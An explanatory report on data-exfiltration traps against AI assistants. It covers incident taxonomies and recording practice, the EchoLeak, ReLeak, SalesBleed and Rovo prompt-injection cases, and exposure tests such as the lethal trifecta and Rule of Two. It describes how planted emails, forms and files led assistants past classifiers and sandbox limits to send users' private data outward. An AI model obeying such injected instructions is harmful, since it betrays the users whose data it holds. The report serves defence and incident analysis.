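ASI03 causes the most disagreement. The office assistant's permissions never grew, since it could read the drive and send mail before the stranger wrote. But it acted as a confused deputy, and a reviewer could fairly call that privilege abuse. If ASI03 covered every such case, it would apply to nearly all data-exfiltration traps and would no longer help to distinguish them. Reserving it for cases where authority increases along the way is more informative. One example is the invoice agent described earlier, which passed a stranger's request to a second agent with power over finance. A team should write down whichever rule it chooses, because analysts who follow different rules will produce figures that can't be compared.

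Microsoft's taxonomy comes from its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. The *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* describes the method as a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists each way a system could fail and then works out what would follow. The resulting taxonomy suits a design review, where a team considers what could go wrong before any incident has happened.

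The first version, published in April 2025, separated failures that arose with agents from older ones that agents make worse. The office assistant's leak belongs to the older group, under "cross-domain prompt injection", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. This is easily confused with "agent injection", a failure in the newer group in which an attacker adds a hostile agent to a multi-agent system.

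Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the first version of the taxonomy as largely forward-looking, drawn from interviews, threat modelling and early experience. A category's inclusion in that version is therefore weak evidence that the failure had already occurred. Version 2.0, from June 2026, adds seven categories after a year of red teaming. Teams with older records should check whether a new category fits some of them better.

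### Coding the office assistant's leak

This example uses the earlier leak, in which a stranger's email led the assistant to send a confidential file from the drive to an outside address. The table groups each scheme's labels by whether they describe the cause, the technique or the consequence.

| Scheme | Cause | Technique or weakness | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 | T0051.001, indirect prompt injection; T0093 for its arrival by email | T0085.001 for the search of the drive; T0086 for the outgoing message | No separate technique |
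| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.039, compromising connected resources | NISTAML.03, privacy compromise |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | LLM01, prompt injection | LLM03, excessive agency | LLM02, sensitive information disclosure |
| OWASP agentic list, 2025 | ASI01, agent goal hijack | ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation | No separate entry |
| Microsoft's failure modes | Cross-domain prompt injection | Not needed for this case | An effect of the failure, so not a label |

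All these labels are correct, and none of them is a translation of another. LLM02 and T0086 both seem to mean "data got out", for instance, but LLM02 would be equally true if the file had left through an image in a reply, and T0086 would not. Small changes in the facts alter some codes and leave the rest alone:

- If the data left when the employee's application displayed a reply, T0077 replaces T0086, and LLM10 describes the weakness better than LLM03.
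- If the assistant coaxed the information out of the employee, NISTAML.036 replaces NISTAML.039.
- If the email planted a false memory that caused a leak a week later, ASI06 applies as well, along with ATLAS's code for poisoned memory, T0080.000.
- If the stranger obtained the assistant's own instructions and not a file, LLM08 replaces LLM02.

Official mappings help an analyst find candidate codes. The 2026 OWASP report relates its ten risks to nine other frameworks in an appendix, and OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 risks from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. But these mappings only relate categories to each other and don't show which ones fit the facts of a case. An analyst who starts from LLM02 and copies every related ATLAS technique will record steps that the attacker never took.

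Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP list for LLM applications and found substantial but uneven alignment. One gap is that OWASP lacks ATLAS's codes for what attackers do to prepare. In the office example, this preparation would include finding out that the company uses an assistant that can send mail. An organisation that records only OWASP numbers leaves out these steps, which may be what would help it spot the next attempt.

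### How one leak becomes several

Suppose the company suffers 12 leaks like this one in a year and gives each of them all three OWASP LLM labels (prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency). Its annual report then shows 12 cases under each label. The counts are accurate, but a manager who adds them up will believe there were 36 incidents.

Allowing only one label per case creates a different problem. If one analyst files seven of the leaks by cause and another files five by consequence, a single problem with 12 instances looks like a moderate injection problem and a smaller disclosure problem. Comparisons between companies can go wrong in the same way, and the totals would not reveal the error.

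The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* codes each case in ATLAS, both OWASP lists and a NIST risk management framework, and allows several codes from each. But its "attack vector" field has separate values for "prompt-injection" and "data-exfiltration". Both describe an induced leak, because the injection causes the exfiltration. Someone who searches that field for exfiltration will miss the leaks that a coder filed as injections.

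Duplicate reports inflate counts too, because a single flaw may appear in a company's advisory, a researcher's blog and a vulnerability database. The dataset's maintainers merge two entries if they share a vulnerability number, a source identifier or a web address, or if their titles are similar and their dates are within a year of each other. The merged entry keeps the codes from both. This lets readers find the case under any of its labels, but the most widely reported cases tend to accumulate the most codes, so code counts partly reflect publicity.

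The dataset's incidents include real breaches, disclosed flaws that may never have been exploited, and attacks that researchers demonstrated. It also has an entry for every probe in a well-known scanning tool, although a probe is a kind of test, not an event. The total number of entries is therefore close to meaningless as a measure of harm, but a separate field marks entries as real-world cases, research and so on, so users can filter them.

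The same OWASP category number can refer to different risks in different editions. LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 list, but in the 2026 list it is unbounded consumption, which concerns runaway use of computing resources. Version 2.0 of the incident dataset uses the 2025 numbers, so a reader with the current list would mistake a case of an over-privileged agent for one of runaway resource use. Respan advises recording the edition with each finding, which the full form "LLM06:2025" does.

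### A minimum record

These problems arise because people interpret the same facts differently and so choose different labels. Recording the facts themselves avoids most of these problems. Five fields are enough to record an induced leak.

| Field | What to write down | Entry for the office assistant | Labels it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The outside content, how it arrived and who wrote it, if known | Email from an unknown outside sender, opened during a summary of new mail | LLM01, ASI01, NISTAML.015, T0051.001 |
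| Data | What left, where it was stored and how sensitive it is | One confidential file from the drive | LLM02, NISTAML.03, NISTAML.039 |
| Channel | The route by which the data left | A message sent with the mail tool | T0086, ASI02 |
| Recipient | Who received the data, and why they should not have it | An outside address with no link to the company | None |
| Authority used | Whose permissions allowed the read and the transfer, and what task the user had set | The employee's access to the drive and right to send mail; the task was only to summarise | LLM03, and ASI03 if authority grew |

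An analyst can work out the labels from these fields, but not the reverse. For example, a reader can't tell from "LLM02:2026" whether the file went to a competitor or to a colleague in the wrong department. None of the five schemes has a category for the recipient, even though whether there was a leak depends on who the recipient was.

A team also needs a rule for what counts as one record. A workable one is to open a record for each combination of a piece of outside content and the user whose authority it acts through. If the assistant attaches ten files to a single message, the team makes one record and lists ten files under "data". If the same email deceives three employees' assistants, the team makes three records with the same source and can report three leaks from one campaign. The team calculates the total number of leaks by counting records rather than codes.

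A team should count leaks by channel to learn which tool to restrict, and by source to learn where hostile content gets in. Either breakdown adds up to the true total as long as each record has exactly one value in that field. If a leak used two channels, the analyst can record the main one in the channel field and mention the other in a note.

Some fields will be empty, especially for a recent case. The maintainers of the incident dataset ask contributors to leave a taxonomy code blank if they are unsure, and the same rule suits the five fields, since readers may mistake a guess about the recipient for a finding. The record should also state whether the case is a confirmed leak, a suspected leak, a failed attempt or a researcher's demonstration. Noma Security's test of GitHub's agent would fill all five fields, so without that statement readers could not tell it from a theft.

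An incident register often has more readers than the confidential file had, so the "data" field should describe the file, not quote it. Pasting the planted text into a ticket is also risky, because it could cause another leak if an AI assistant later reads the ticket. It is safer to store the original text where no agent can read it and put only a reference to it in the record.

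## Documented cases and what they show

Four published cases show how data-exfiltration traps work against commercial assistants: EchoLeak and ReLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce, and a pair of findings on Atlassian Rovo. In all of them, security researchers planted the outside content to prove that a leak was possible, and no theft from a real customer is publicly known. The vendors' fixes mostly closed particular outbound channels. The assistants still receive text from strangers and can still read private data. Researchers have twice found a new way to get data out of a product after its vendor closed an old one.

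### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. To answer a question, it retrieves relevant material from the user's emails, chats and files and adds it to the model's context. EchoLeak could extract any data in that context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that used a single email, whose sender needed no account with the target company. The attack got past several defences in turn, including the classifier that Microsoft uses to detect injected instructions. The data left inside a web address in Copilot's reply. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click a link or approve anything.

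Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found the EchoLeak flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May. The flaw became public on 11 June, when *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described it as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called it an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products.

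Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* traced the exposure to the settings Microsoft shipped, so it did not depend on a customer's mistake. A security review that looked only for changes to the default settings would have missed it.

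The patch narrowed only one of the three conditions, outward communication, by closing one route. Copilot still read email from outside and searched private files, as ReLeak later demonstrated.

### SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. In the SalesBleed demonstration, the agent leaked company names and deal sizes. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the agent could have leaked anything its query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts.

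The outside content arrived through a web form of the kind many companies put on their public sites for prospective customers to leave their details. Anyone could fill it in without logging in, and Salesforce copied each submission directly into the customer records. The text stayed there until an agent processed it during ordinary work. The data then left through a network request that Salesforce's control on outgoing links failed to stop.

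Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, reported the weaknesses to Salesforce in June 2026. Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August, and Zenity published on 24 September. Poireault mentions no victims, but also does not quote anyone who looked for them.

Researchers had used the same web form a year earlier in an attack called ForcedLeak, which sent data to a web address that Salesforce's controls still trusted after its registration had lapsed. According to BeyondMachines, researchers disclosed ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and on 8 September the company began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. This was broader than a patch for one link because it was meant to block every unapproved destination. Of the vendors' measures in these cases, it came closest to removing a condition outright, but SalesBleed evaded it about nine months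 later.

The August 2026 fix addressed outward communication by repairing the control on destinations. Strangers can still add text to the records through the web form, and the agent can still query those records. A control on destinations protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet, but only if it covers every kind of request the system can make.

Salesforce had also tried requiring human confirmation. An August 2025 entry in its *Security Advisories* lists eight agent actions that would now need a person's approval, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. All eight change something, but SalesBleed only required an agent to look up records and display its output, so the approval requirement would not have interrupted it.

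### Two routes into Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an assistant that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores company documents. It can read whatever the signed-in user can read. If a company had connected SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the material there was exposed too, according to PointGuard AI's *RovoBlast Turns Enterprise AI Search Into Data Exfiltration*.

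Two security companies independently found data leaks in Atlassian Rovo in August 2026. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how PromptArmor placed instructions in an uploaded file. Rovo then collected tickets and documents and sent them out using its own tool for retrieving web addresses, without asking anyone to approve the transfer. Varonis used a link that opened Rovo with the attacker's instructions already entered, which required one click from the user.

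The Varonis route put a stranger's text where the user's request to Rovo normally goes. A defence that treats only retrieved documents as untrusted would not help there. The text is still outside content, so an investigator should classify the resulting leak as a data-exfiltration trap.

The Hacker News (2026) could confirm a fix for only one of the two routes, and not for PromptArmor's. If Atlassian stopped links from supplying instructions, that fix narrowed the first condition by removing one way for an outsider's text to get in. On the evidence from August, PromptArmor's route still met all three conditions. A company that uses Rovo should ask Atlassian about the current status of that route rather than assume it has been fixed because the report is old.

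PromptArmor also found that the leak still worked after an administrator switched off Rovo's web search. The Hacker News notes that PromptArmor is the only source for this. The finding is plausible, because searching the web and fetching a given URL are different functions, and turning off one may leave the other on. An administrator could then wrongly believe that the assistant had no outbound channel.

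PointGuard AI reports that nobody has publicly confirmed an attack on a real Rovo customer.

### ReLeak, a year and a half after EchoLeak

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs, the research team at the network security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. The team was largely a continuation of the Aim Security team behind EchoLeak, since Cato had bought Aim in September 2025.

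The data Copilot could read was again the user's work email, chats and files, and the outside content was again an email. The user did not have to open it. When they asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email from the inbox along with other material. A "zero-click" attack of this kind therefore still needs someone to use the assistant.

The three attacks differed in how the data got out. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the channels:

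- an image in Copilot's reply, which a Microsoft service fetched from an outside server;
- a link in a document that Copilot had saved, which Microsoft's background processing later followed;
- program code that Copilot ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access.

The sandbox failure matters most to anyone who relies on a vendor's documentation. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) points out that the block on outbound traffic failed even though it was a documented feature.

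Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code route on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, 87 to 109 days after Cato reported it. All three fixes were on Microsoft's servers. Each closed one outbound channel, so it addressed only the third condition.

Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells products that protect AI systems, so it has a commercial reason to be pessimistic, but comparing the two cases supports much of its claim. The attacks entered by the same route and reached the same kinds of data. Copilot had since gained the ability to write files and run code, and each new ability gave data another way to leave. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions failed to block any of the three attacks.

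Cato knows of no customers affected by the flaws. The summary at the top of Faisal's article attributes to Microsoft the stronger claim that no customers were affected, but the body of the article cites only Cato. The weaker claim is safer to repeat, because Cato can't see the logs of Microsoft's customers and could easily miss a theft.

### Severity scores and CVE numbers

A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The four cases received very uneven treatment.

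| Case | CVE | CVSS score | Condition the fix narrowed | Extent of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | 9.3 | Outward communication | One route |
| SalesBleed | None in Poireault's account | None in Poireault's account | Outward communication | Repaired a control that covers many destinations |
| Rovo, through a link | Not established | Not established | Outside input, probably | One route |
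| Rovo, through a file | Not established | Not established | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| ReLeak | CVE-2026-124115 (images), CVE-2026-124132 (documents), CVE-2026-78501 (code) | 8.6 for the code route | Outward communication | Three routes, fixed separately |

The scores are hard to compare because they depend on a few yes-or-no judgements. One such judgement affected the scores for SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw that Varonis found, which let an attacker steal emails and files after the victim clicked a link. Varonis called it critical, Microsoft scored it 6.5, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Microsoft counted the click as a mitigating factor, while the database's score was reportedly based on the assumption that no click was needed.

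The CVSS formula reproduces both numbers. For an attack that works over a network, is easy to carry out, needs no account and harms only confidentiality, version 3.1 gives

$$S = 6.42 \times 0.56 + 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times U$$

rounded up to one decimal place. The first term measures the harm and the second measures how easy the attack is. $U$ is 0.62 if a user has to do something and 0.85 if not. With a click the sum is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5. Without one it is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. If the assessor also decides that the harm spreads beyond the flawed component, a different version of the formula applies and the zero-click score becomes 8.6, the same figure that Microsoft gave ReLeak's code route. An identical set of stolen emails can therefore produce any of three scores.

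Reports disagree even about the published scores. The Next Web checked the records for SearchLeak and found a score of 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the database, so either the database changed its entry or the report of 7.5 was wrong. Severity labels can also differ from scores. Microsoft rated ReLeak's code route "critical", but its score of 8.6 is "high" under CVSS, where "critical" starts at 9.0, so Microsoft's label must come from a separate scale.

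A CVSS base score also doesn't reflect how much a particular company's assistant can read, which is what that company most needs to know. Security Buzz's *Salesforce Vulnerability Chain Exposes AI Agent Risks* gives ForcedLeak a score of 9.4. That score is the same whether a company's agent could read only a list of trade-show contacts or every contract in its customer records, though the company had little to lose in the first case and a great deal in the second.

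CVE numbers are also a poor way to count cases. EchoLeak's several bypasses share one number, ReLeak has three numbers for one publication, and SalesBleed may have none. A company that tracks AI flaws by CVE would find four entries for the two Copilot cases and possibly none for Agentforce, and could wrongly conclude that Agentforce was safer.

For an online service, a CVE is mostly a public notice. The EchoLeak entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* gives no version number for the affected product, because Microsoft updates Copilot for everyone at once. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which concerns a different flaw, states that customers don't need to do anything. But a patch can't reverse a leak, so customers can still use such a notice to decide whether to search old logs for signs of one.

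### Evidence of criminal use

The four cases prove that the attacks worked on real products. They are not evidence that criminals used the attacks, and there is less public evidence of that.

The clearest sign of criminal interest is a set of phishing emails, found by Barracuda, that real attackers sent to real inboxes. The emails don't show whether any assistant obeyed and sent data out. The s1ngularity malware, which used AI agents to search for secrets, and MITRE's Realized rating for exfiltration through agents' tools are weaker evidence, because neither shows that outside content caused a leak.

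None of these findings documents a complete theft, in which a stranger's content led a victim's assistant to send private data to a criminal. Such thefts may still have happened. Defenders should treat criminal use as likely and its scale as unknown.

ReLeak is a set of demonstrations. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), a Brazilian report, explains that Cato's team created the attacks to find weaknesses and build defences. Simonovich's summary says that Cato "uncovers" three attack chains, and the researchers' own account does not describe a campaign, which in security writing means a series of attacks by one group on real targets. However, the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, refers to a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". Microsoft had fixed all three flaws by the time TechRadar published the article on 5 December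 2026.

"Hackers" is easier to defend, since people in the field use the word for researchers as well as criminals. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) opens by saying that a flaw allowed hackers to take users' data, then explains that they were researchers from Varonis, so a reader who stopped after the first sentence would have recorded the incident as a crime.

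An incident register should list a case as criminal only if a report identifies both an attacker other than the person who found the flaw and a target that had not agreed to be tested. A statement that a flaw "allowed attackers to steal data" meets neither requirement, because it describes only what was possible.

### Why public counts may be too low

Victims of a successful leak have little reason to investigate. In the attack that researchers carried out and Ars Technica described, the victim clicked one link, and data kept leaving after the victim had closed the chat. The security software that companies install on employees' computers did not detect the attack.

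Logs may also make it hard to trace a leak to the attacker. In ReLeak's image route, a Microsoft service made the request that sent data to the outside server. The company's own network records would tend to show a connection to Microsoft, which is normal for a company that uses Copilot. In the document route, the leak occurred later, when background software processed a saved file, so an investigator who examined only the minutes after the employee's question could miss it. BeyondMachines describes a similar delay in ForcedLeak, where planted text could remain inactive until an employee's routine request triggered it.

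Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak deserves some weight because vendors can see more than their customers can. But outsiders can't check the statement, and it covers one flaw in one product.

A simple calculation shows why an empty public record is weak evidence. Suppose that 50 companies lost data to such traps in a year, and that each theft had a 2 per cent chance of being noticed, traced to the assistant and made public. The chance that no case at all became public would be

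$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

or more than one in three. The 2 per cent is only an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure. If half of all thefts became public, 50 of them would almost certainly leave a trace. The absence of confirmed victims therefore counts against very widespread theft, but is compatible with dozens of cases if detection is as poor as the demonstrations suggest.

### Why public counts may be too high

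Other errors push the numbers up. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry titled *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). According to its AI-generated summary, the flaw, which Varonis discovered and Microsoft patched, allowed attackers to steal emails and authentication codes. The entry belongs in the monitor, which also covers hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm, but anyone who counts every entry as a theft will overcount.

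Vendors' incident lists have the same problem. PointGuard AI lists the Rovo findings as an incident while noting that no exploitation was confirmed. The company sells security for AI systems, and a longer list of incidents makes the need for its products look more urgent.

Duplicate reports add to the overcount. Within two days of Cato's publication, ReLeak had appeared on an American news aggregator, a Brazilian site, a Pakistani site and TechRadar. At least two of these drew on the same article by BleepingComputer, a security news outlet. AIAIAI.FYI states that it checked its story against one source. Counting articles would record one set of demonstrations as four incidents.

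Incident counts can be too high because people mistake demonstrations for thefts, and too low because some thefts are never connected with an assistant. OWASP's incident data is subject to both errors, which do not cancel out. Removing the demonstrations from a public list gives a more accurate count of known thefts, but does not help an analyst work out how many went unnoticed.

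## Judging whether a system is exposed

Public incident lists can't tell a company how likely its own assistant is to leak, so the company has to examine the assistant itself. A data-exfiltration trap needs outside input, private data and an outbound channel. An assessor therefore works through four steps:

1. List everything the system can read.
2. Mark every input that an outsider could write to.
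3. List every outbound channel.
4. Find the tasks in which all three meet.

### Building the exposure inventory

The list of readable data should be based on the system's permissions rather than its everyday use, because a trap could obtain files the system rarely opens. The office assistant may open only a few files on a typical day, but the list should include all 5,000 on the drive. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "reachable surface" for the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The list should also include credentials, since a password in a readable file may give access to other systems.

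To mark the inputs, the assessor asks who could have written or altered each item, regardless of who owns the storage. The customer records in SalesBleed, for example, belonged to the company but contained text written by a stranger.

Outbound channels are harder to list because many of them don't look like ways of sending data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) points out that any tool able to make a web request can carry data out, even if it only loads an image or gives the user a link to click. A tool that reads web pages should therefore be listed both as a source of untrusted content and as an outbound channel, because it requests each page from an outside server.

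The inventory also needs a date, because a connector that can only read today may be able to write after its next update. OpenAI advises companies to keep such new actions off until the responsible person has reviewed them.

### Entries that are easy to miss

Anyone with editing rights can change a shared document, even if it looks internal because it sits in the company's own drive. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had steered the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, with a few words in a Google Doc. A shared document that the agent can edit may also belong on the list of outbound channels.

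Calendar entries can also both bring in untrusted content and carry private data out. Someone who knows an employee's email address can usually send an invitation, and Glama's *The lethal trifecta* (2025) names malicious invitations as a source of untrusted content. An agent that can invite guests can put private data in the event description they receive.

Memory kept between sessions counts as an input that outsiders can reach whenever the agent can write to it after reading untrusted content. It is easy to overlook because no outsider writes to it directly. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that keeps its memory in files it can edit. An attacker who gets the agent to alter those files can keep influencing the agent after a restart.

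An assessor has to include the programs that display an agent's output, because links and images that an interface loads by itself don't appear on any list of the agent's tools. Willison (2026) described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Although only the user received these messages, they could contain images from outside servers, and opening a message could send data to those servers.

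Data can also leak through approved destinations. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, restricted its web traffic to certain domains, but one of them was an Anthropic service on which customers store files. PromptArmor showed that data could end up in an attacker's account on that service. The inventory should record who can receive data at each approved domain, as well as who owns the domain.

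Users also add untrusted content when they install skills, which are packages of instructions that teach an agent a task. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) warns that a useful-looking skill can contain instructions to steal data.

### Finding the tasks where the conditions meet

Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a case in which an agent was connected to two sets of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. One set fetched web pages and the other converted files to text. A hostile page led the agent to read a local file and send it to the attacker. Each action looked valid on its own, and the harm was visible only in the sequence.

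Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, developed toxic flow analysis to find such sequences. The method maps the orders in which an agent could call its tools, and marks how far each tool's content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. A toxic flow is a sequence that combines untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send data out.

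Invariant Labs argues that an assessor must consider every possible combination of tools. Ten tools have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, counting the empty one, but the search for leaks is smaller than that. Each condition needs only one tool to supply it, so every dangerous combination contains a dangerous group of three tools or fewer. Ten tools form

$$\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{2}+\binom{10}{3} = 10+45+120 = 175$$

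such groups. Sometimes one tool is enough. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues, read private code and publish changes.

An automated scan of tools can't fully determine whether a system is exposed. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) checks combinations of skills for access to private data and for outside communication, but leaves exposure to untrusted content for a separate test. Two companies can connect the same file-reading tool, but only one of them may have let strangers edit the files.

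For the office assistant, four ordinary tasks give this result:

| Task | Outside content | Private data | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the overnight mail | Task needs it | Task needs it | Agent has it anyway |
| Find a figure in a confidential file | Agent has it anyway | Task needs it | Agent has it anyway |
| Answer a supplier's question about a contract | Task needs it | Task needs it | Task needs it |
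| Tell a courier the office's opening hours | Agent has it anyway | Agent has it anyway | Task needs it |

All four tasks are exposed, because the assistant keeps all its tools in every task and could open the mailbox during any of them. Only the supplier's question needs all three conditions, so the company could remove the exposure from the other three tasks and the assistant could still do them.

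### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison introduced the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025 as a warning to people who combine tools from different sources, and advised them to avoid the trifecta entirely. In October 2025 Meta published a related test for developers, the *Agents Rule of Two*, under which an agent should have no more than two of three properties, labelled A, B and C, within a session.

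| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | A: processes untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | B: private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect | Communication that could carry data out | C: outside communication or any change of state |
| Scope | The agent's combination of tools | One session, which begins with a fresh context |
| If all three hold | Remove one | Remove one, start a new session or supervise the agent |

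Meta's properties are at least as broad as Willison's conditions, so an agent with the lethal trifecta also has A, B and C, but an agent can have A, B and C without the trifecta. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta* describes an insurance agent that reads claim documents and can approve payments. A forged claim could make it pay an attacker without leaking any private data, so the trifecta doesn't cover this case. The Rule of Two covers it because the payment system is sensitive and a payment changes its state.

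Meta illustrates each permitted pair with an agent that manages email. With B and C, the agent can read private mail and send messages, but it processes mail only from trusted senders. With A and C, it can read anything and write to anyone, but it works in a test environment without sensitive data. With A and B, it can read strangers' mail and private mail, but it can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft.

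Each pair relies on a control to remove the third condition, and that control can fail. The agent with A and B still sends mail, so its safety depends on the list of recipients or the person checking. Such a list can go out of date, as Salesforce's did in ForcedLeak. The agent with B and C is exposed if a trusted friend forwards a stranger's message. An assessor should therefore count a condition as absent only after testing the control that is supposed to remove it.

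Willison (2025) welcomed the Rule of Two in *New prompt injection papers* but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can't change anything that matters. Meta nevertheless replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The new label is more accurate for leaks too, because even Meta's example of a web research assistant with A and C has whatever the user typed, and a hostile page could try to obtain that.

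### Objections to the two tests

The most practical objection is that useful assistants need all three conditions. Answering the supplier is a normal part of office work, and an assistant that couldn't do it would be much less helpful. Meta concedes that some uses people want, such as background processes that nobody watches, will be hard to fit into its rule.

Some tasks can be split into phases. Duffield, a software developer, suggests letting an agent search the web for research first, then removing that ability before it touches private data. Meta permits the same kind of switch, provided the agent doesn't switch back. An agent that returned to the web with private data still in its context would meet all three conditions again. The method suits research better than correspondence, because the answer to the supplier has to leave the company after the assistant has read the contract.

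For tasks that can't be split, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. Human approval is less reliable than it sounds. Willison reports a study, published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which only 13.6 per cent of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command placed among routine requests. He prefers to restrict the outbound channels because that condition is the easiest to remove without making an assistant much less useful.

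Security agencies from Australia, the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand took a stricter position, advising companies to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That advice would rule out the office assistant as it stands. Avoiding the combination does have drawbacks, but they don't make the combination any safer.

Both tests also treat sensitivity as yes-or-no, so an assistant that can read one confidential file gets the same result as one that can read 200. This limits either test as a measure of risk. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege (giving a system only the access its current task needs) and warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail. An assessor can use either test to identify the exposed tasks, then rank them by how likely a leak is and how much it would release.

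The Rule of Two can also miss risks that carry over between sessions. Suppose the office assistant reads a stranger's email on Monday, with sending switched off, and saves a note to its memory. On Tuesday it can send mail but can't read messages from outside. Each session seems to have only two properties, yet the note can bring the stranger's instructions into a session that has private data and an outbound channel. Instructions can spread the same way when one agent reads the web and passes a summary to another. Agents may also share private data. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes systems that store personnel records and financial details from different agents in one shared session.

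Meta's wording provides part of the reply, because a new session must start with a fresh context, and a session that loads Monday's note doesn't. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) turns this into a rule that software can enforce. The software keeps a set $\Pi_t(a)$ of the properties that agent $a$ has acquired by time $t$ in a session, and never lets

$$\{U, S, X\} \subseteq \Pi_t(a)$$

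where $U$ is untrusted input, $S$ is sensitive data and $X$ is a channel that reaches outside or changes something. A property stays in the set after the agent loses the access that brought it, and any sub-agents inherit it. The agent can't clear the set by asking for a new session. The method assumes that the system discards memory when a session ends, however, and it can't follow data passed to an unrelated user or program.

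*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a similar record of an agent's past actions, which the surrounding software keeps so that the model can't alter it. The software blocks forbidden combinations of actions, but someone must first list a combination for every harmful outcome. Neither method protects a system whose designers overlooked some of its shared memory. The assessor should therefore treat everything that shares memory, files or messages as one system and apply the tests to the whole.

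### The yearly chance of a leak

Suppose one hostile message reaches the office assistant each week, and each message causes a leak with chance $p$. The chance that one message fails is $1-p$. If the results are independent, the chance that all 52 fail is $(1-p)^{52}$, so the chance of at least one leak in a year is

$$1-(1-p)^{52}$$

This is about 41 per cent if $p$ is 1 per cent, and about 5 per cent if $p$ is 0.1 per cent. An attack success rate that looks very low in a test can therefore mean an uncomfortable risk over a year. The number of attempts matters as much. If a hostile message arrived on each of 250 working days, the figures would rise to 92 and 22 per cent.

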